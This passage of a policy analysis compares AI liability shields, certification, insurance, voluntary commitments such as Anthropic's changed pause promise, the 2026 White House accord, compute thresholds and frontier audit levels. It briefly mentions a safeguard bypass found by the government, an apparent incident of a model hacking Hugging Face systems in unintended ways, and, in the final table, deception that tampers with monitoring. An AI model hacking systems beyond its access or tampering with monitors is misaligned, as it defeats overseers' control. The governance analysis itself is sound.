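The bill stalled that year, and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said it would return with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Later versions offered almost no legal protection. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) suggest that legislators dropped the presumption early in 2026. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a June version that instead set up a state commission to write safety standards. An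 August amendment removed the commission too, which the software industry group BSA welcomed.

Governor Newsom signed a cut-down version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, one of two Californian laws from that month on who may audit AI. It requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge developers market rates but forbids fees that depend on the result. Developers don't have to use these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

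That clause gives developers little they didn't already have, as the consumers' lawyers had pointed out. California now has a way to recognise good auditors but has given developers hardly any legal reason to hire one.

### Ohio and Illinois

Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would create a presumption against liability when a licensed certifier has verified a model, according to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026). The presumption would cover only the risks that the certifier was licensed to check and did check. For example, a cybersecurity certificate would not help in a lawsuit over a chatbot that encouraged self-harm.

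Although Ohio's bill and California's amended one both use the term "rebuttable presumption", Ohio's presumption is far stronger. To rebut it, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that misconduct from a fixed list led to the injury. The list includes recklessness but not ordinary carelessness, so a developer could injure someone through carelessness and owe nothing.

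One very good feature of the list is that a developer loses its protection if it fails to tell the certifier about a newly discovered risk, or ignores a correction the certifier ordered, and someone gets hurt as a result. This would give the developer a strong reason to keep its certifier informed between audits. BillTrack50 records that the bill went to a committee in February 2026.

SB 3444, introduced in Illinois in February 2026, would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer would have qualified by publishing a safety plan, without a certifier's approval, as long as it hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it.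 Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped to draft AI liability bills, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, pointed out that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind.

SB 3444 would have kept developers liable for small accidents and excused them for large ones, which is the wrong way round. Ball suggests that a legislature could instead weaken or remove the liability shield above a certain level of harm, for example $500 million of property damage, so that developers still fear the worst outcomes.

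In May OpenAI told the state senate that it did not support the shield and had only been silent about it. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which became the Illinois audit law.

| | What the developer must do | What it gets | What defeats the protection |
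|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Meet a private certifier's standard | No liability for customers' misuse | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Have the model certified | Complete defence for injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, after April 2025 amendment | Have the model certified | Presumption of due care | Any admissible evidence to the contrary |
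| California SB 813, as enacted | Nothing compulsory | A court may consider that an audit took place | Not applicable |
| Ohio HB 628 | Have the model verified for a specific risk | Presumption against liability for that risk | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the injury |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety plan | No liability for the largest disasters | Intentional or reckless conduct |

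Other states have been more cautious. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 ordering a study of certification, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot soon afterwards.

### Would the certifiers be strict?

Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost, methods and technical standards. The danger is that they compete by being lenient, since developers choose and pay them. The Senate committee warned of a race to the bottom for this reason.

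Suppose a certifier can win another client, worth $5 million a year in profit, by relaxing its standards. Doing so raises the chance that the government will revoke its licence by two percentage points a year. If the licence is worth $100 million in future profits, relaxing its standards costs the certifier only $2 million a year on average, so it relaxes them. If it also had to deposit $200 million and would forfeit the money along with its licence, the average cost would rise to $6 million a year, more than the new client is worth.

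Under Ball's proposal, the government body would also review each certifier's licence periodically and could revoke it for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations. All of that certifier's clients would then lose their protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers with a reputation for leniency.

But the threat may be too severe to use. If one certifier covers half the industry, revoking its licence exposes every client to lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong, so officials would be tempted to settle for a warning. They may also have trouble telling a lax certifier from a strict one before a disaster, because both have clean records. Ohio's bill would require the attorney general to revoke a certifier's licence if a verified model caused material harm of the kind it was licensed to prevent, but revocation would come too late for the victims and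 could punish a good certifier for bad luck.

California's ban on fees that depend on the result helps only a little, because a developer unhappy with the result can still hire a different certifier the next year. Having the state assign certifiers, as Newsom's advisory panel suggested for auditors, would solve this. Assignment would also remove the competition for clients that Ball hopes will keep certifiers efficient. For catastrophic risks that loss seems acceptable, and the state could still give more work to the certifiers that found the most problems.

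Even a strict certifier can't fully replace liability. Suppose that after getting its certificate, a developer discovers a precaution that costs $10 million and cuts the chance of the $2 billion misuse disaster by two percentage points. The precaution is worth $40 million to the public. An unprotected developer with a 40% chance of having to pay for the disaster would take the precaution, because it reduces the developer's expected liability by $16 million. A fully protected developer would gain nothing from it, apart from any effect on its reputation, unless the certifier demanded it. The Senate committee called this a "check-the-box" approach to safety.

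A narrower liability shield would preserve more of the pressure on developers to prevent harm. The best combination of existing ideas would be a shield that covers only misuse, as Ball proposes, and only risks that the certifier had tested for, as in Ohio. It would end if the developer hid a new risk, and it would not apply to ordinary negligence in very large disasters. Each of these limits would also make the certificate less valuable to a developer.

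### How an insurer can discipline a developer

An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money when the developer causes harm, so it has a stronger incentive than a certifier to check carefully. It can inspect the company, charge more for risky practices and refuse to cover a model that hasn't passed certain tests. It can also exclude some risks and make the developer pay the first part of any claim.

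In the earlier example, a developer expected to bear only a quarter of the damage from a $1 billion accident, so it skipped a $6 million audit that would have cut the expected damage by $10 million. If the law makes the developer insure against the full $1 billion, an insurer that sees the audit report can lower the premium by about $10 million. The audit then saves the developer about $4 million after paying for itself. If the policy covered only $250 million, the premium would fall by $2.5 million, and the developer would skip the audit again.

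Insurance can also make developers less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. It is worst when the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one and charges both the same. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect, so that buying insurance reduces harm. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

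Insurance can improve safety only if companies would otherwise take too little care. Trout finds many reasons to think that AI developers take too little: they might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be overconfident. They also underinvest in safety research because competitors share the benefits. Insurance has less to correct in small accidents and faulty products, since a developer that annoys its own customers will lose them. It could help most with catastrophes that hurt people outside the market.

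Whether insurers achieve that potential depends on the kinds of risk, customer and insurer involved, and on the structure of the insurance market. Critics of regulation by insurance have found cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, failed to coordinate, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Ball's critics expect much the same failures from competing certifiers.

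Trout therefore recommends replacing a competitive market with a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A sole insurer can't lose customers to a more lenient rival, and it keeps the full benefit of the inspections and safety research it pays for. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy this cover. The mandate would also have to bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because these leave the risk with that company.

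The paper favours rules that make one party responsible for an accident regardless of fault. An insurer can then estimate the chance of an accident without also guessing what a jury would consider reasonable. Unpredictable liability has driven insurers away before. Ball recalls that in the 1980s makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment couldn't afford insurance or couldn't get it at all.

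The case for a single insurer is persuasive for inspections, but that insurer would hold a great deal of power. If the law makes insurance compulsory and only one company sells it, refusing to insure a developer is like refusing it a licence. A mutual run by today's leading labs could also overcharge a new competitor or demand to see its secrets. The government would need to supervise the insurer's prices and hear appeals.

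### Nuclear power and losses nobody can insure

The American nuclear industry already has most of this arrangement. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage per accident, far less than a serious accident might cost. Congress required operators of large reactors to buy all the available insurance, added $500 million of government money, and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

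Since then the industry has taken over the government's share. Each plant site now carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's roughly 95 large reactors have to contribute afterwards, up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and these contributions add up to about $16 billion. The operator's liability stops there, and Congress has promised to consider further help for the victims.

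Because operators share the bill, each has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect and rate its members' plants. The mutual insurer that covers the plants themselves requires its members to belong to the institute. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, well within the first layer of cover.

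A much worse accident would exhaust the fund. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, roughly $190 billion, including dismantling the plant. The American fund would cover less than a tenth of that.

The AI industry has far fewer companies to share the cost. If six developers each contributed $166 million on top of a single $500 million policy, the total would be about $1.5 billion, only one and a half times the smallest property loss that California counts as catastrophic.

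| Size of loss to cover | Needed from each of 95 reactors | Needed from each of 6 AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $11 million | $167 million |
| $16 billion | $163 million | $2.6 billion |
| $100 billion | $1.05 billion | $16.6 billion |

The largest developers could probably pay $2.6 billion. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was raising money at a $900 billion valuation. But a contribution of $16.6 billion would take most of a year's revenue from the hypothetical developer that earns $20 billion a year. That developer might also have to pay just as an AI catastrophe was turning customers and investors against the whole industry.

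Nuclear risks are also easier to pool than AI risks. An accident at one reactor rarely damages another company's reactor, but a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on several competitors' models at the same time. An accident can also destroy a plant worth billions of dollars to its owner, whereas a developer keeps its model even if the model has helped to kill people. American reactors, like orphan drugs, need federal safety approval, which AI models don't.

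A shared fund for AI would still help cover losses of a few billion dollars, and the inspections might prevent some larger ones. The government becomes the insurer for any losses beyond the fund, whether or not it has agreed to. It should at least charge developers in advance for this coverage, or set the safety conditions that a private insurer would have set.

### Why weaker liability weakens the reward

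The $80 million value of the shield in the earlier example depends on a 40% chance that courts would make an unprotected developer pay. If courts decided to treat developers like gun manufacturers and the chance fell to 20%, the shield would be worth $40 million. The developer would then stay uncertified rather than spend $50 million to earn the shield, and it would also have less to fear from victims' lawsuits.

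A broad statutory shield also weakens developers' incentive to accept certification or buy insurance. If Illinois had passed SB 3444, a developer could have escaped liability there for its largest disasters by publishing a plan, and would have had little reason to submit to a certifier or insure against those disasters. Companies that lobby for weaker liability therefore also reduce what a government can require in exchange for legal protection.

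A legislature can make the shield more valuable by making liability more certain. If the law held uncertified developers responsible for serious misuse regardless of fault, and the chance of having to pay rose to 90%, the same shield would be worth $180 million a year. Certification would then be attractive even if the shield were narrow and left victims most of their rights. But this requires a binding law, which developers would resist because it would increase their liability.

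## What voluntary commitments have delivered

A government can obtain voluntary commitments from AI companies in weeks, without passing a law. Companies lose little by making these commitments but can lose much more by keeping them. The oldest date from 2023, so there is now some evidence of which ones companies kept and what they did when keeping one became inconvenient.

### How 16 companies scored

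The White House commitments of 2023 contained eight promises, and in July 2024 Apple became the 16th company to sign them. Wang and colleagues divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

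The average score was 52% in the published abstract by Wang and colleagues, but 53% in the body of the paper. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 0% and 100% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 14% and 100% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 25% and 100% |
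| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 25% and 100% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 0% and 100% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% and 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 0% and 100% |
| Securing model weights | 17% | 0% and 67% |

The paper also gives 23% as a second average for securing model weights. The two averages differ only because Palantir has full marks in one table, while the text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero.

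Companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interests. In the detailed scores from Wang and colleagues, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only five published safety evaluations, and eight showed that outsiders had red-teamed their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

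The overall average slightly overstates how well companies did. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they don't generate audio or images. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average falls to about 46%. Companies could also earn points despite conflicting practices. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

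A more important limit is that the researchers counted only public disclosures, although just one of the eight commitments was a promise to disclose anything. A company might guard its model weights very well and sensibly keep quiet about it. The 17% therefore measures what companies disclosed, and their actual security may be better. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators for weight security, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security without helping thieves.

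The study also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership might encourage good practice, or the companies that joined might already have been doing most of what they promised.

### A better test from the chemical industry

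Researchers have compared members of a voluntary scheme with non-members in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Four years later, the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. They agreed to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and protecting workers. In its early years the programme had no compulsory outside checks, and the association didn't expel members that fell short.

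*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compares the plants of companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical companies. It uses federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 and accounts for each plant's size and industry and the toxicity of its emissions. Companies with worse pollution relative to their industry were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members.

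A plausible explanation is that the programme improved the reputation of every member, so a company could benefit while leaving the expensive work to others. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, later matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. The association eventually made outside certification compulsory.

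The comparison between Responsible Care and the AI commitments isn't exact. Early signatories of the White House commitments scored an average of 69%, against 45% for late ones, which suggests that the commitments first attracted the more careful AI companies, or at least the more open ones. Responsible Care may also have led non-members to improve by raising expectations for the whole chemical industry, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

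But these studies were possible only because a 1986 federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases, whether or not they had joined a voluntary program. No comparable record exists for AI. A voluntary AI program could be doing as badly as Responsible Care did, and researchers who have only the companies' own publications would struggle to notice.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

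Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a voluntary commitment that became burdensome to keep. The policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

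In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They agreed to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

Anthropic (2026) reports that the need to comply with its own policy pushed it to build classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but it is some evidence that a promise without a legal penalty can change a product.

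On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the unilateral commitment to pause. It gave three reasons:

- Its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.
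- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might not be able to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states is currently impossible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

An executive gave a blunter reason to TIME, which Semafor quotes: unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

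Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts will review those reports in certain circumstances, although the company said in February that its current models did not yet require this.

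Anthropic could have kept the promise formally by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them. It says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's intent, and changing the policy openly was more honest. The company also made the change before reaching the higher levels, so it didn't continue past a limit it had set. Its reasoning about competitors is also sound, because one developer achieves little by stopping alone.

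All of this was predictable in 2023, though, and the promise to pause was valuable only if it held under exactly these conditions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no lab's safety promises are worth anything. That last conclusion goes too far, given the classifiers, and it is fairer to say that the promise worked while the company could keep it without giving up too much.

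A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no fine, so only other losses, such as those from angry customers and departing staff, can outweigh the gain. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion gained $50 million by skipping an audit, and a modest scandal might cost it that much. If a pause would cost it a tenth of its turnover, it would save $2 billion by breaking a promise to pause, and a scandal would have to cost 40 times as much to outweigh that.

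Version 3.0 is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, but no institution is responsible for deciding whether Anthropic still complies with them. Anyone who tried would have to track frequent revisions, since Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between February and the end of May.

### A test that Britain didn't get

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the consent of their developers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, although similar American organisations did get access. The model was released with relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic considered it its most advanced for cybersecurity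 and the life sciences, where outside testing would be especially useful.

Anthropic has not said why it denied Britain access to its new model, and it declined to comment to the Financial Times, which broke the story. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of that report, adds that a week earlier the company had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. In June the government had temporarily barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models after finding a way around their safeguards. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the new model, but nobody has confirmed this.

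If the suspicion is right, the company's attitude to safety had little to do with it. A developer may be willing to have its models tested and still put its own government first. The British government had no legal right to insist. At around the same time, OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so pre-release testing has continued, but only for developers that choose to take part.

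### The June order

American pre-release testing also depends on consent. By May 2026, all five leading US labs had testing agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When it announced the latest three, CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what a model can really do. This is a substantial achievement for a voluntary scheme. However, the centre has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so a future administration could easily close it.

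The White House wanted something more formal because Anthropic's Mythos had shown how many software flaws a model could find. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of an executive order would have made review before release mandatory. By May, review had become voluntary, and companies could submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported this.

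President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had spoken to him since the previous evening. Semafor credits the three, among others, with persuading the White House to call it off. According to PYMNTS, Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for this. Trump said he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China.

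Trump signed a weaker version of the AI order on 2 June. It gives the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days, a compromise between the draft's 90 and the 14 that companies wanted, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the change "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying their releases. He also said the order would apply only to new models with a big jump in hacking ability.

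The cut may be smaller than it looks, because the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* places the 30 days before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". If a company gives a model to selected partners two months before selling it to the public, the government could have it three months before the public does. If partners and customers get the model on the same day, the government has it for 30 days at most before then.

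The order also directs agencies to build a classified benchmark, which the director of the National Security Agency will use to decide which models are covered. Participating developers may help the government choose the trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Congress could still create a licence, but no agency can use the order as a basis for one.

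The government finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that companies are free to ignore it. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

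### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September is a one-page document that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump. Other executives attended the meeting but didn't sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory promises four layers of control:

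1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the people who run and check them.

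The accord goes further than the binding laws in one respect. Its controls apply during training as well as deployment, and they should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This wording describes the attack on Hugging Face rather well, whereas most of the statutes would be hard to apply to it.

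The accord repeats several weaknesses of the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that promises be precise, fit each company's business and allow the public to verify them. But the accord calls for "robust" controls without defining the word, and Nvidia, which mostly sells chips, signed the same text as OpenAI. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditors' findings.

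On 3 December the White House added deadlines to the promises. The six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. From 1 January, anyone can ask each company whether it has formed its team and hired its auditor, while a promise to advance safety research never allowed such a specific question. But the auditors will start a month before the standards are due, so at first they may have to judge each company against controls it designed itself. A company that misses a deadline still faces no legal penalty under the accord.

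### When breaking a promise is illegal

Consumer-protection law can give a voluntary promise some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, including misleading claims that no law required a company to make. It has to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their choices.

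Privacy policies show how this can work. Facebook told users they could keep information private, then let others see it. In 2012 it settled the FTC's charges by accepting an order to stop misrepresenting its practices, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Such a delay is typical because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so a large penalty comes only if the company breaks a promise again after accepting an order.

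An AI company would be easiest to catch in a false statement of fact, such as telling customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had. A claim to have "robust" controls is much harder to disprove. It is harder still to show that a promise about the future was a lie, because the company may have meant to keep it.

Anthropic's change to its promise to pause would be a poor case for the FTC. The company announced and explained the change, so customers who paid afterwards knew the new terms. The FTC did act against Gateway Learning in 2004 after it changed its privacy policy, but Gateway had applied the new terms to data it collected under the old ones. Its customers couldn't take their data back, whereas Anthropic's customers can cancel their subscriptions if they dislike the new policy.

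A company can also argue that no customer relied on promises it made to a government, though this argument is weaker if the company advertised them. Enforcement depends on politics too. An FTC sympathetic to the industry could decline to sue, although state attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk avoids much of the dispute over customer reliance because it applies to such statements directly.

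Consumer law is much better at punishing companies for lying than for abandoning a commitment. It may also discourage companies from making specific commitments, because vague ones are safer for them.

### A path to law or a replacement for it

Supporters of voluntary commitments think they let companies try out practices, so that legislators can then copy what works. Critics think the commitments let politicians claim to have acted, which reduces the pressure for a law.

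Safety frameworks are the best evidence for supporters of voluntary commitments. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for the laws of California and New York and for the EU's rules. California passed its law two years after Anthropic published its first version. Without those documents, legislators would have had to work out for themselves what a framework should contain, and companies could have said the requirements were impossible to meet.

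The American states, however, copied only the part of the voluntary practice that companies found easy. The European code includes a commitment not to proceed with a model that exceeds the developer's own limits, but the states didn't require companies to say when they would stop. Anthropic then abandoned this more difficult part of the practice.

Laws can also influence voluntary commitments. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, and the accord's promise of outside audits followed in September. The Illinois law may not have caused that promise, since audits had been under discussion for years, but companies that will need an auditor in Illinois by 2028 gave up less by promising the president one.

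Critics can point to the federal government. The companies intended their 2023 commitments to last until regulation on the same issues took effect, and more than three years later Congress has passed none. The June order began as a mandatory review and ended as an optional one that explicitly creates no licence. The accord says only that "it may make sense to codify" its steps as the technology develops.

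But promises clearly didn't remove the pressure to legislate elsewhere. Illinois passed its law a month after the June order, and three frontier AI bills were before Congress within ten weeks of the accord. Nobody can know whether those bills would have advanced further without the accord. The evidence fits a modest version of both accounts, in which voluntary practice influences what a law contains, but accidents, elections and lobbying have more influence on whether it passes.

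A voluntary scheme is also more useful to legislators when they can see more of it. Anyone could read Anthropic's policy, criticise it and turn parts of it into a bill. The federal testing framework is much less useful to them because it is unpublished, so they can't copy it or find out whether companies follow it. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train their models to do well on a published hacking test. The government could still publish the names of the companies that took part, how long each test lasted and whether any company delayed or changed a release because of the results.

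## Which approach scales to more developers, models and countries

The number of models covered by frontier AI laws is likely to grow much faster than the number of companies that make them. As models become more capable, each one takes longer to check and is worth more to its developer. Regulators also have to deal with foreign developers, some of whom sell nothing that a government could ban or reward.

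### More models above the same line

When the Biden administration first used the threshold of 10^26 computing operations in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a large database of AI models, forecasts in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that about 30 models will be above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It projected the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time, and assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest much as they were in the past.

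The forecast ranges from 10 to 80 models in 2027 and from 61 to 528 in 2030. It leaves out models that developers never announce, and counts a base model and its later versions as one. At the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI had identified 33 models by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models that are far from the frontier. More efficient training has the opposite effect, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, gives the example of distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. New York's act originally covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed them.

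*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how quickly this problem appeared. Shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which used the 10^26 threshold, OpenAI released o1. Its abilities came largely from a new training method and from spending more time on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

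Even measuring the computing used to train a model is difficult. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed training run, or let a model keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states could differ on which of these operations count, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

The $500 million revenue test goes out of date more slowly. At 3% inflation, it would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. Its main weakness is that a company can spend billions on research before it has much to sell.

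A legislature could let the computing threshold rise with the frontier. In Epoch's median scenario, only about 11 new models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the computing of the largest training run. But a rising threshold could exempt models that are still dangerous, because a model that can help make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one.

Incentive-based requirements depend less on a good threshold than binding ones do. Any developer can apply for a certificate, and a developer with a harmless model can ignore the scheme. The government doesn't have to predict which models will be dangerous, but the scheme doesn't constrain a dangerous model if its developer doesn't apply.

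### Regulating companies instead of models

In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, the law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

They compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole company. An AI developer can similarly create danger without training a new model, for example by failing to protect a secret algorithm or by giving one model access to another. A model with no specialist knowledge of biology might become dangerous when it works with a weaker model that has some.

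Company-based regulation scales well because a developer that releases ten models still has one security department and one board. The American state laws already take this approach in part, since a large developer writes one framework for all its frontier models. However, those laws cover a company only if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

A spending threshold covers whoever reaches a dangerous capability first but may miss those who follow. If the cost of reaching a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years, and a company could reach it while spending far less than the threshold.

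Maldonado would instead have a federal agency define frontier models by the capabilities that create the risks, and update the definition regularly. That addresses the right problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought them under the law. It would work better to combine the two ideas, so that a spending threshold could cover the largest companies automatically and a regulator could add individual models based on its own tests, much as the European Commission can already designate a model below its threshold.

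### What an audit involves

Supervising whole companies requires auditors who can examine more than a model's answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. An auditor first agrees with the developer on the scope of the audit, then collects documents, interviews staff and tests the models. The auditor should choose the tests and check that the model being examined is the one customers use. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft, but not negotiate the conclusions. The final report states how much assurance it offers, and the public gets a summary or a redacted copy.

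The paper defines four levels of assurance. Its cost estimates are very rough, and the dates for the higher levels depended on investment that may not have happened.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible, as seen in January 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; differences between written policy and practice | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
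| 2: moderate | Months; deeper access to models, incident records and staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and decisions | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

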